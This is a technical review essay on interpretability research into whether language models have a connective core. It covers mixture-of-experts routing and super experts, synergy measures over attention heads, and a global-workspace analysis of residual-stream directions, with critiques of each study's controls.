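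Training can also balance the load on experts across a whole batch of texts instead of within each text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the two methods and finds that experts specialise more by domain when the load is balanced only across the batch. An expert can then run for most tokens in a physics text and few in a legal one and still have an average load overall. So an expert that looks dominant on one set of prompts may not be dominant in general.

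### A hub by design

A shared expert easily meets the concentration criterion, and removing one does a lot of damage. Dai and colleagues tested this in a smaller model that used one shared expert and seven of 63 routed experts per token. When they replaced the shared expert with an eighth routed expert, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, and perplexity from 6.1 to 11.2. Running four routed experts instead of seven raised the loss only to roughly the 1.867 of an older design. Replacing the shared expert therefore increased the loss about ten times as much as dropping the three lowest-ranked routed experts.

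But the rest of the model had learned to work with the shared expert always on, so removing it would be disruptive whatever its function. The loss measures general prediction, so this test also can't show whether the damage is selective. The number of shared experts hardly matters if the model trains with that number from the start. Versions with one, two and four shared experts reached losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared experts.

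Dai and colleagues made all 16 experts shared in one of their comparison models, which amounts to an ordinary model with a large MLP. The MLP of any standard transformer is in effect a shared expert, because it runs for every token. If that were enough to make a component a connective core, every such MLP would qualify, even with random weights.

### Testing for a core and a periphery

Routed experts are more interesting than shared experts because training determines which of them become heavily used. One way to look for a core among them is to build a graph of the experts in a layer and link each pair according to how often both run for the same token.

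Network scientists call a graph core-periphery if it has a dense central group and a sparse outer one. In the ideal version, which *Reconstructing networks* (2020) credits to Borgatti and Everett, all core nodes link to one another and peripheral nodes link only to the core. Real graphs are messier, so *Identification of core-periphery structure in networks* (2014) fits a statistical model in which the probability of a link depends only on the groups of the two nodes. The graph has a core if

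p(core–core) > p(core–periphery) > p(periphery–periphery)

According to *Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (2012), a network can have both a core and modules, for example a core that serves several modules. That combination is the closest to Shanahan's idea.

Differences in how often experts run can be enough to produce a core in a graph that links experts by how often they run together. Suppose that three of 64 experts each run for 60% of tokens. If six experts run per token, the other 61 each run for about 6.9%. Even if the selections are otherwise unrelated, two busy experts run together for about 36% of tokens, a busy and an ordinary one for 4%, and two ordinary ones for 0.5%. The graph then has a clear core, even though no pair of experts is specially related. Dividing each figure by the product of the two experts' frequencies gives 1 for every pair, which removes the core.

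*Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network* (2017) points out a drawback of this correction. If the core nodes have more links to one another than a degree-preserving null model predicts, they must have fewer to the periphery. The peripheral nodes then need extra links among themselves to keep the same totals, so they no longer look sparse. A core can pass this test only if the network contains at least one other group. For experts, the natural candidates would be groups for different subjects, each running with the same core more often than frequency predicts.

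No published study appears to have fitted such a model to experts. *OLMoE* (2024) calculates how often one expert runs when another does and finds few strong pairings within a layer, apart from some groups of two or three. *BuddyMoE* (2025) finds that some pairs of experts in one layer run together much more often than others. It treats experts that often run together as possible substitutes for each other, which is nearly the opposite of treating them as a core.

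### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, make the strongest claim for a core among routed experts. They sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU test into nine domains and averaged the router's scores within each. An expert was a candidate if it ranked in the top K in more than 80% of the domains. The candidates that best combined a high rank with a stable one formed each layer's "standing committee" of one to five experts.

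The table shows the committee with the largest share of the routing weight in each model. The last column gives the share those members would have if the same K experts ran every time with equal weights.

| Model | Layer | Members | Share of weight | Share with a fixed, equal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| OLMoE | 16 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |

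The two columns are close, so the high shares mainly mean that the same set of experts ran in every domain, with little further concentration inside that set. The same arithmetic explains why Qwen3 has the most unequal weights, with a Gini coefficient of 0.947 (0 means all experts have equal weight). Yan Wang and colleagues link this value to the larger pool of experts, but any fixed set of eight from 128 would score at least 0.938.

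The committees may look the same across subjects because the routing was recorded only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove that tokens with similar vectors must receive similar router scores, and suggest that committees reflect information the inputs share.

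A second test by Yan Wang and colleagues supports this doubt. They repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees with large shares. They take this as evidence that the committees don't depend on the test format, but the members mostly changed. In the 14 layers for which they list both results, only 8 of the 28 experts in the web-text committees also belonged to the committees for test questions. Chance would give about one, so membership is partly stable.

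Masking one layer's committee cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and raised the share of questions without an answer from 3% to over 35%. Yan Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with masking random or equally busy experts. That comparison is important because the committee in layer 10 is a single expert, and masking it left only 9% of answers correct. Some of the harm may come from the masking procedure.

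### Super experts

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* includes the missing controls. It searches the early layers for experts whose outputs contain extreme values and skips them whenever the router selects them. For comparison, it skips the same number of randomly chosen experts in the same layers.

| Model | Super experts | Average score, unchanged | Without super experts | Without random experts |
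|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% |

The scores for DeepSeek-R1 come from harder tests of reasoning and programming. Qwen3 did almost as badly on similar tests, where its score fell from 69.4% to 4.0%. The super experts are the same whatever text the model reads, and they stay the same after post-training.

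Without its super experts, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 42.4% on school mathematics problems but only from 79.5% to 76.1% on easy science questions. This difference could mean that the model lost a connective core, which should impair multi-step reasoning but spare routine answers. It could also mean that the model can no longer sustain a long answer, which would make it fail the mathematics problems even if it could still combine information. Those problems need much longer answers than the science questions, and on a harder set of mathematics problems the damaged model repeated itself until it ran out of space.

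The mechanism also suggests that super experts are not a core. They produce the massive activations that turn the first token into an attention sink, and removing them cut attention to that token by about 90% in Qwen3. Their router scores are exceptionally high at the first token, while scores at other tokens are spread more evenly. An expert can therefore be indispensable because of what it does at one token per text, and ranking experts by how often they are used could easily miss it. Its contribution at that token is nearly constant, so it fails the test of variable content.

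This effect may come from a few dimensions within experts rather than from whole experts. *Less is MoE* (2026) masked twelve internal dimensions of Qwen1.5-MoE's experts and reduced attention to the start marker in the middle layers by about 70%, while masking a set of redundant dimensions changed almost nothing.

Super experts explain only part of the damage from removing experts. When *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models* (2026) halved the number of experts run on prompt tokens, the loss on the answer rose from 1.10 to 2.64 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 0.22 to 1.64 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Restoring the super experts on those tokens had no clear benefit in either model. Lower-scoring ordinary experts evidently contribute something that the super experts can't replace.

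Future models may need super experts less. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Next weakens attention sinks with gates, and that gpt-oss does so with a learned term in its attention scores.

### What ordinary experts specialise in

If a few experts formed a core, the others should be specialists that it connects. Experts specialise, but rarely in a whole subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts with narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that one expert can have many unrelated tasks. The study took the 20 learned features that best predicted when each expert would run and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared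 with about 16.6 for random features and one for an expert devoted to a single subject.

Specialisation by language varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English and found a preference for one language in 56% of a Qwen model's experts, but in only about a quarter of a Nemotron model's. Specialisation by domain also varies with depth. *DBES* (2026) reports almost none in the first layers of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM 4.6, and more in the later layers of Qwen3-235B than in those of the other two.

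Neurons show the division by subject more clearly than experts do. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash. In each layer, the study selected the 6.25% of expert neurons that contributed most to a domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected by chance.

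Heavily used experts could create some of this overlap, because their neurons contribute more often. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert supplied the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The real overlap within a domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher. They also found that 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons exclusive to a domain, and that tokens from that domain went to these experts more often. When they corrected for how often each expert ran, the link between neurons and routing weakened but did not disappear.

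These results don't rule out a shared population of neurons, since the neurons used for different domains overlap two to four times as much as chance predicts. Zhou and colleagues trace part of that overlap to common tokens found in every kind of text. Processing these tokens is routine, like the committee's processing of words such as "the" and "which", and does not integrate information from different specialists.

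Routing also changes as a model generates text. Xi Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, and the later layers used almost identical experts for both. Expert use diverged once the model began to answer the question. When the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but the loss on the model's answers rose substantially. Recording routing only on prompts can therefore make experts look permanently shared when the overlap is temporary.

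### Experts can't confer

The experts in a layer process the same vector in parallel, so none receives another's output, even if they often run together. Like any MLP, an expert depends on attention heads for information from other parts of the text.

Experts can affect one another only through the residual stream, so a core of experts would have to span several layers. The shared experts are the best candidates because they run on every token, whatever the router selects. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 52 shared experts in 26 layers, and each can affect every shared expert in later layers. The architecture guarantees these paths, so a test for a core should measure whether training made the connections between shared experts stronger than those between other components.

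Their output varies with the token, unlike a super expert's contribution at the first token, so they are better candidates than the super experts. But nobody seems to have shown that they combine separate pieces of information. Matched one-fact and two-fact questions could test this, as they could for attention heads. Another test is to measure synergy between experts, which is the information they carry jointly but not separately.

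## Synergy between attention heads and the middle layers

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), which Shanahan co-authored, comes closest to claiming a connective core in language models. It reports a "synergistic core" in the middle layers of several models. Correlation is a poor guide to the joint information in such a core, because two units correlate most strongly when they carry the same information, whereas a core has to combine different information.

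### Two bits and a target

Mutual information, I(A; Y), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose A and B are two coin tosses, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, a rule called XOR. Knowing either toss alone leaves Y as uncertain as before, but knowing both determines Y, so the one bit of information they provide about Y is pure synergy. If A and B are instead two copies of one bit and Y is that same bit, either copy is enough to determine Y, and the information is pure redundancy.

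Most cases are mixed. Partial information decomposition splits the information that A and B give about Y into four parts:

I(A, B; Y) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

I(A; Y) = redundancy + unique to A

I(B; Y) = redundancy + unique to B

These are three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of the parts. A common choice, the minimum rule, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y). The table shows the results in bits.

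| Target Y | From A alone | From B alone | From both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One bit, with A and B as copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both coins are 1 (AND) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| The full list of both coins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the coins are unrelated and each gives a different bit of the list, yet the rule finds one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) describes the usual objection to a similar rule, which is that it treats sources that give the same amount of information as if they gave the same information.

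No definition has every property that researchers want. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) includes a proof about redundancy measures that are never negative, are zero in the last row, and never increase when the target becomes less detailed. The AND result is less detailed than the full list, so such a measure must also be zero for AND. But either coin can rule out Y = 1 by landing on 0, which looks like redundancy.

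### Synergy that persists over time

A brain or a language model has no single target, since all its parts change together. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) therefore decomposes the information that two components carry about their own joint future. Each of the four parts can turn into any of the four at the next step, which gives 16 combinations. Only 15 equations are available to calculate them, so the method again needs one extra definition.

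The synergistic-core study uses two of the 16: redundancy that stays redundant and synergy that stays synergistic. An example of the second is a pair of bits that change at random, except that matching bits always still match at the next step and differing bits always still differ. Neither bit alone helps predict either bit at the next step, but together they provide one bit of information about it, which is whether the two will match.

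*A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to scans of 232 brain regions in 100 people at rest. Redundancy was relatively high in sensory and motor regions, and synergy in regions associated with memory, social cognition and cognitive control. Synergy also made up a larger share of the information flow in human brains than in macaque brains, while the share of redundancy was the same.

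### A rank for every head

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues adapted the brain study to language models in four steps:

1. They gave each model 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue, and had it generate 100 tokens in response to each.
2. At each token, they recorded the size of every attention head's output vector.
3. For every pair of heads, they calculated the persistent synergy and redundancy from one token to the next, averaged over the prompts.
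4. They averaged these values over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads once by synergy and once by redundancy, and subtracted the second rank from the first.

In a model with 100 heads, a head with a synergy rank of 90 and a redundancy rank of 30 would score 60. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, the analysis used experts instead of heads.

In all the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models shown, the average score was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

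The scores are relative, so a positive score doesn't mean that a region has more synergy than redundancy, as Luppi and colleagues note about their own ranking. The scores in a model always add up to zero, so every model has some "synergistic" heads unless all its scores are zero. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes a weak peak look as high as a strong one.

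They then built two graphs of each model, one weighted by synergy and one by redundancy. The synergy graph had higher global efficiency and the redundancy graph had higher modularity, as in the human brain. This match is weaker evidence than it seems. In a weighted graph where stronger links count as shorter, doubling every weight doubles the efficiency but leaves modularity unchanged. Luppi and colleagues attribute the efficiency of the brain's synergy graph to its strong links. The language-model study does not describe equalising the two graphs' weights or comparing the graphs with random ones, so its synergy graphs may be more efficient only because the synergy values are larger. The modularity of the redundancy graphs is also unsurprising, since redundancy in the brain data closely follows ordinary correlation, which tends to create clusters.

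### Removing and training the synergistic heads

To test whether the synergistic heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched heads off one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from their original values. In all four models tested, this order changed the probabilities more than a random order did. The researchers also added random noise to the weights of some heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Noise in the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy the most, and noise in the redundant heads lowered it the least.

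Neither test separates the effect of a head's synergy from the effect of its layer. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so removing them first can leave several neighbouring layers with few working heads, while random removal spreads the loss across all layers. Wang's ablation of a module in the small GPT-2 controlled for this by drawing the random heads from the same layers as the module. The same control here would show whether removing synergistic heads has a larger effect than removing other heads from the same layers.

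The damage may also not be specific to tasks that require a model to combine information. Mathematics problems require this, but the study reports no matching test on routine tasks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have removed middle layers from language models with little loss. They suggest that the tests in those studies didn't require much integration. Comparing easy and demanding tasks after the same ablation would test this explanation.

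The training experiment used one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only the most synergistic half of its heads, only the most redundant half, or a random half, with five runs of each. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the best accuracy on MATH, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the redundant half. The standard deviations measure variation between runs, so these differences can be large even when the gain in accuracy is small. If the standard deviation were 0.2 percentage points, for example, an advantage of 5.0 standard deviations would be a gain of one percentage point.

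Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, produced no significant difference between the three halves. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which could happen anywhere in a model, while reinforcement learning encourages general skills. That is possible, but the two experiments also used different training data. The positive result with reinforcement learning came from only one model, with no control for layer, so it could also mean that reinforcement learning works better on middle layers for reasons unrelated to synergy.

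### Synergy between unrelated heads

The odd result for two unrelated coins also appears when measuring synergy across time. Suppose each coin keeps its value at the next step. Each coin's value perfectly predicts its own future but carries no information about the other coin, so combining them adds no information. The minimum rule correctly finds no persistent redundancy. But it counts one bit of redundancy between the two coins' pasts about their joint future, and one bit between their futures about their joint past. Solving the remaining equations then gives two bits of persistent synergy, offset by negative values among the other combinations.

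For any two unrelated series, the same calculation gives

persistent synergy = 2 × the smaller of the two series' information about its own next value

Two heads could therefore look highly synergistic just because the sizes of their outputs change slowly. If early heads react to individual tokens while middle heads follow something more lasting, such as the topic, this effect alone could produce a peak in the middle layers. The pattern in Pythia-1B doesn't rule this out, because a model has to learn to follow a topic.

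A simple null model would pair one head's outputs from one response with another head's outputs from a different response. The heads can't have interacted in such a pair, so any synergy that remains is an artefact. Luppi and colleagues ran a similar check on the brain data. They scrambled each region's signal to remove the correlations between regions, and the links they had found between synergy and other features of the cortex disappeared. The language-model study doesn't report a check of this kind.

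Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, also call for null models. They mainly argue that researchers use words like "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely, and that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcome. The synergistic core is one of their three main examples, but they write in their guidelines that pairwise synergy between a language model's units "needs null", and warn that estimates from limited data tend to inflate synergy.

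### The choice of definition

It isn't entirely clear which definition of redundancy the study used. Its methods section gives a rule called I_min, which takes the smaller amount of information separately for each value of the target and then averages. But Rosas, who co-wrote the study, says in a paper with Riedl that the study used the minimum rule, which averages first and then takes the smaller amount.

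The two rules can give quite different results. Suppose a card is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and one source reveals whether it is red while the other reveals whether it is green. The minimum rule gives 0.92 bits of redundancy and 0.67 bits of synergy, while I_min gives 0.58 bits of redundancy and 0.33 bits of synergy. Both rules give the odd result for two unrelated coins.

The choice may matter less in practice. Mediano and colleagues compared the minimum rule with a very different definition on 1,053 sets of real and simulated data, and the results had a correlation of 0.95. However, they compared a measure that sums several of the 16 combinations, not persistent synergy alone. There are other definitions, such as the one in *Decomposing past and future*. Mediano and colleagues recommend checking results with more than one definition, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report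 results for only one.

### One number per head, two heads at a time

The size of a head's output leaves out most of what the head does. The vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−3, −4) all have size 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², so a head could switch between completely different messages without changing the recorded series. Size may largely reflect how active a head is, because heads that attend to a sink add very little to the residual stream. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is a simplification. Size alone can't be used to test for variable content, which requires looking at the direction of the vectors in the middle layers as well.

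Measuring pairs also misses synergy among larger groups. If a target depends on whether three coins show an odd or even number of heads, no two of the coins give any information about it, but all three together determine it. A full decomposition quickly becomes impractical as the number of components grows, and Riedl and Rosas put the limit at about five. The study also left out MLPs, except for the experts in DeepSeek.

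### A core without a rich club

The synergistic core consists of the heads ranked above a cut-off, most of which lie in a band of middle layers. In the noise experiment it contained a quarter of all heads, which is too many to call a small set of hubs. A head's score is an average over its pairs with every other head, so two heads in the core may have little synergy with each other. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report neither a rich-club coefficient nor a participation coefficient, so their study doesn't show whether the core heads connect to each other or across modules.

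The brain study gives another reason to distinguish the two kinds of core. Luppi and colleagues found that synergy was relatively stronger between regions with no direct fibre between them, and redundancy between directly connected regions. Shanahan's original proposal defined the core by its direct connections. High synergy therefore isn't evidence of dense wiring, though the two cores could still share many regions, since hubs may help distant parts of the brain combine information.

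No independent group seems to have repeated the language-model study. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024) links synergy to flexible learning in much smaller networks, but it shares several authors with the later language-model study.

Riedl and Rosas propose testing whether models trained to reason step by step have less synergy within each pass than ordinary models. They expect less because written steps let a model combine information over many tokens, and they would count equal or higher synergy as evidence against this idea. The relative ranks always add up to zero, so comparing models would require absolute synergy values and the missing null model.

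## Broadcast by directions in the residual stream

The synergy study recorded the size of each head's output but not its direction. Directions are more reliable candidates for a core than channels, because rotating the residual stream can remove a hub channel, whereas a direction rotates together with everything that reads from it. A core could therefore consist of directions that many components write to and read from, without any special set of heads or neurons.

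*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set of directions in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers first looked for directions linked to words the model might produce, then tested whether the rest of the model processes those directions differently from others.

### The Jacobian lens

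A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one channel of the final residual stream changes with one channel of the stream in an earlier layer. The Jacobian lens for a layer takes four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
2. In each text, compute the Jacobian from every position in that layer to the final stream at the same position and all later ones.
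3. Average these tables into a single matrix, J.
4. Multiply an activation h by J, then apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

W is the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores, and norm is the usual rescaling. Each row of WJ is one token's J-lens vector, a direction in that layer that tends to make the token more likely, immediately or later in the text. A direction might promote a word for reasons peculiar to a single text, but the averaging removes most such effects.

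For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model and match the next token in the last few layers. The lens is useful from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, a range that includes the middle layers where synergy peaked in other models.

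### Defining the J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has channels, so with enough J-lens vectors one can build almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added with positive weights.

The limit on how many J-lens vectors can be combined affects which activations the J-space includes. Suppose a stream has only two channels and three J-lens vectors, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. If only one vector is allowed, the J-space is three rays, and an activation at 30° has 75% of its squared length (cos² 30°) along the nearest ray. If two are allowed, the J-space fills the plane, so it includes every activation.

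In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers. They never explain more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions explain. They represent a smaller number of separate ideas, since many of the active words are related. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any point in the list, and one or two in any single layer.

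### One concept, many uses

The J-space does well on the test of variable content, which attention sinks and massive activations fail. Gurnee and colleagues tested it by swapping concepts. If an activation contains 3 units of the "France" vector and none of the "China" vector, the swap changes it to contain none of "France" and 3 units of "China", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After this swap, the model gave the correct answers for China to prompts about the capital, language and continent of France.

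Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer the most likely one. Doubling the swap strength raised the number to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so either the model handles some concepts outside the J-space or single-token vectors capture them badly.

Most of the information about a concept lies outside the J-space, but it has less influence on the answer. For 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the researchers estimated each concept's direction without using the lens and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part, which held 10–15% of the variance, produced the expected new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part did so 28% of the time, and 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

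Changing these directions also affected some abilities much more than others. When the model read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it said the language was French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions, grammar judgements and classifying opinions as positive or negative barely changed.

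The spared tasks mostly let the model choose an option or copy words from the prompt, whereas many of the damaged ones, such as translation and writing sonnets, require new text. The removal might therefore harm the model's ability to produce words more than its ability to combine information. One result against this explanation is that performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, which requires more text but leaves less to hold internally.

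A single J-lens vector isn't a hub in Shanahan's sense. The "France" vector can carry only how strongly that one concept is present, so it takes the whole set of vectors to carry varied content. The vectors are more like messages than like the brain regions that relay them, so the transformer components that relay the vectors would be better candidates for hubs.

### MLPs and broadcast heads

To see whether the model's weights favour these directions, Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of equal length into each MLP and measured the output:

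gain of v = size of MLP(v) / median size of MLP(random direction)

In the early layers, J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1, no more than random directions. Their gain rose to about 10 in the middle layers, then fell near the end. The directions that individual neurons in the previous layer write to had a gain of about 1 throughout. Gain is an approximate measure, because in normal use an MLP receives a direction mixed with everything else in the stream.

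A broadcast must reach many neurons, but a high gain could come from a few that respond very strongly. An appendix therefore examines connections to individual neurons and finds that directions aligned with the J-space connect to them more strongly and more broadly than other directions do.

MLPs can't move information between tokens, so the researchers also looked for attention heads that relay J-lens vectors. They scored each head on how much it amplifies the vectors and how faithfully it copies them. A faithful head turns the "France" vector into something closer to "France" than to other words. They ranked the heads in the middle layers by the worse of the two scores and called the top 1% broadcast heads. As a null model, they applied the same random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which preserves the angles between them. The best heads for the rotated vectors scored much lower on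 both measures.

They then set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero and compared the effect with removing an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lens's top 25 tokens retained, in the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads) | 0.09 | no loss |
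| Next-token predictions that changed | 5% | 2% |

In the second row's test, the researchers add a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the residual stream while the model reads a user message mentioning that someone may have implanted a thought. The model has to name the thought, which requires information about the concept to move from the message's tokens to the answer. Without the broadcast heads, this usually fails.

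This is better evidence than the synergy study's ablations, because the random heads came from the same layers and the model's ordinary predictions barely changed. But the researchers chose these heads because they copy J-lens vectors, so it isn't surprising that removing them stops the copying. A harder test would use questions that combine facts from distant parts of a text. A graph like Wang's could also show whether the broadcast heads connect densely to one another, as hubs in a connective core should.

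### The comparison with a brain

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache compare the work with their own version of workspace theory. They had exchanged several rounds of questions with the Anthropic team, which ran further experiments in response.

Dehaene and Naccache see a close functional parallel, because the J-space has limited capacity and its contents are available for report and for many kinds of reasoning, while routine processing carries on without it. The structure is less similar, because their theory predicts a dedicated population of brain cells with long fibres, whereas the J-space consists of directions spread over ordinary units that also carry everything else. They consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious, but it matters a great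 deal to the question of a connective core, which is about how a network is connected.

A brain's workspace also sustains its activity through loops, which a transformer lacks within a single run. Dehaene and Naccache suggest two partial substitutes: successive layers can act like successive moments, and each token the model produces feeds into the next run.

They also looked for ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of one item into the workspace. One of the added experiments gave the model a blend of two country names:

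blend = (1 − α) × first name + α × second name

In early layers, activity changed gradually as α rose from 0 to 1. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to the pattern for one country and then switched abruptly to the pattern for the other. This resembles the competition in Shanahan's account. But the whole activation switched in much the same way as its J-space part, so the switch is weak evidence of a competition for entry to the J-space in particular.

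### What the lens might select

Anthropic published the invited replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims: that a model has a set of representations it can report and reason with; that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and where it goes; and that this stream connects specialist modules, as workspace theory requires. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. On the third, Gurnee and colleagues agree that they have not shown that the rest of the model consists of separate modules.

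Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so it should tend to find directions that also have large effects inside the model. The method could therefore account for part of the wide broadcast. They call the evidence from broadcast heads "inconclusive at present" because average scores could hide heads that relay only fragments of the J-space.

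The random rotation doesn't settle this, since it also moves the vectors away from the directions that affect the output most. A closer null model would use directions that affect the output just as much but aren't linked to particular words. Selection doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the lens selects its vectors the same way in the early layers, where MLPs don't amplify them. However, its readings in those layers are mostly noise.

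Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect something like the J-space in any capable model that predicts text one token at a time. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 in a single run, a model has to represent the 7 somewhere, and the residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next. If many parts of the model can produce or use the same concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient. Some of those uses involve outputting the word for that concept, which would pull the shared direction towards the one that makes that word more likely.

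Nanda offers this as a reason to believe the main result, and his commentary reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is less convinced by some of the structural details, which he suspects may not hold in every model. His argument also makes the resemblance to a brain less remarkable, since a shared format for concepts could arise without hubs linking modules, simply because multi-step prediction needs one. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a model trained only to predict text, which fits this view.

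### Whether a workspace does any work

A network can have all the parts of a workspace without using them. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built small language models in which several modules compete to put messages into a shared workspace, which then broadcasts the mixture to all of them. In one design, a single module could read all the facts in a story. Two models with this design answered every test question correctly, including ones that required combining facts. Neither setting the broadcast to zero nor replacing it with the broadcast from another question changed any of 2,048 outputs, because the single module combined the facts on its own.

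The models made some use of the workspace through their output stage, which could read it directly. With the workspace zeroed there, they got 405 fewer of the 2,048 answers right. The broadcast to the other modules did not contribute to the answers.

Ablation can show whether a model depends on a broadcast, but not what the receiving module does with it. He and Wu therefore designed a test for models in which one module knows who holds each object and another knows where each person is. In the first story, Jeff has the football. He is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second story, Bill has it and is in the kitchen. They run the model on the first story, ask where the football is, and replace the first module's message with its message from the second story. There are three informative answers:

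- "Room" means that the second module ignored the new message.
- "Kitchen" means that it passed on an answer the first module had already worked out.
- "Hospital" means that it combined the new message, Bill, with its own knowledge.

The table shows results for five designs. The last, the model in which one module reads everything, had a different task and a simpler version of the test.

| Design | Correct | Correct without the broadcast | Effect of the replacement |
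|---|---|---|---|
| Facts split between two modules | 98% | 24% | 97% combine |
| First module can read all facts | 100% | 24% | 100% combine |
| Same, but second module's facts unreliable in training | 99.8% | 9% | 99.8% pass on |
| Split facts, with a second route between modules | 71% | 68% | 21% switch to combining |
| One module reads everything | 100% | 100% | no change |

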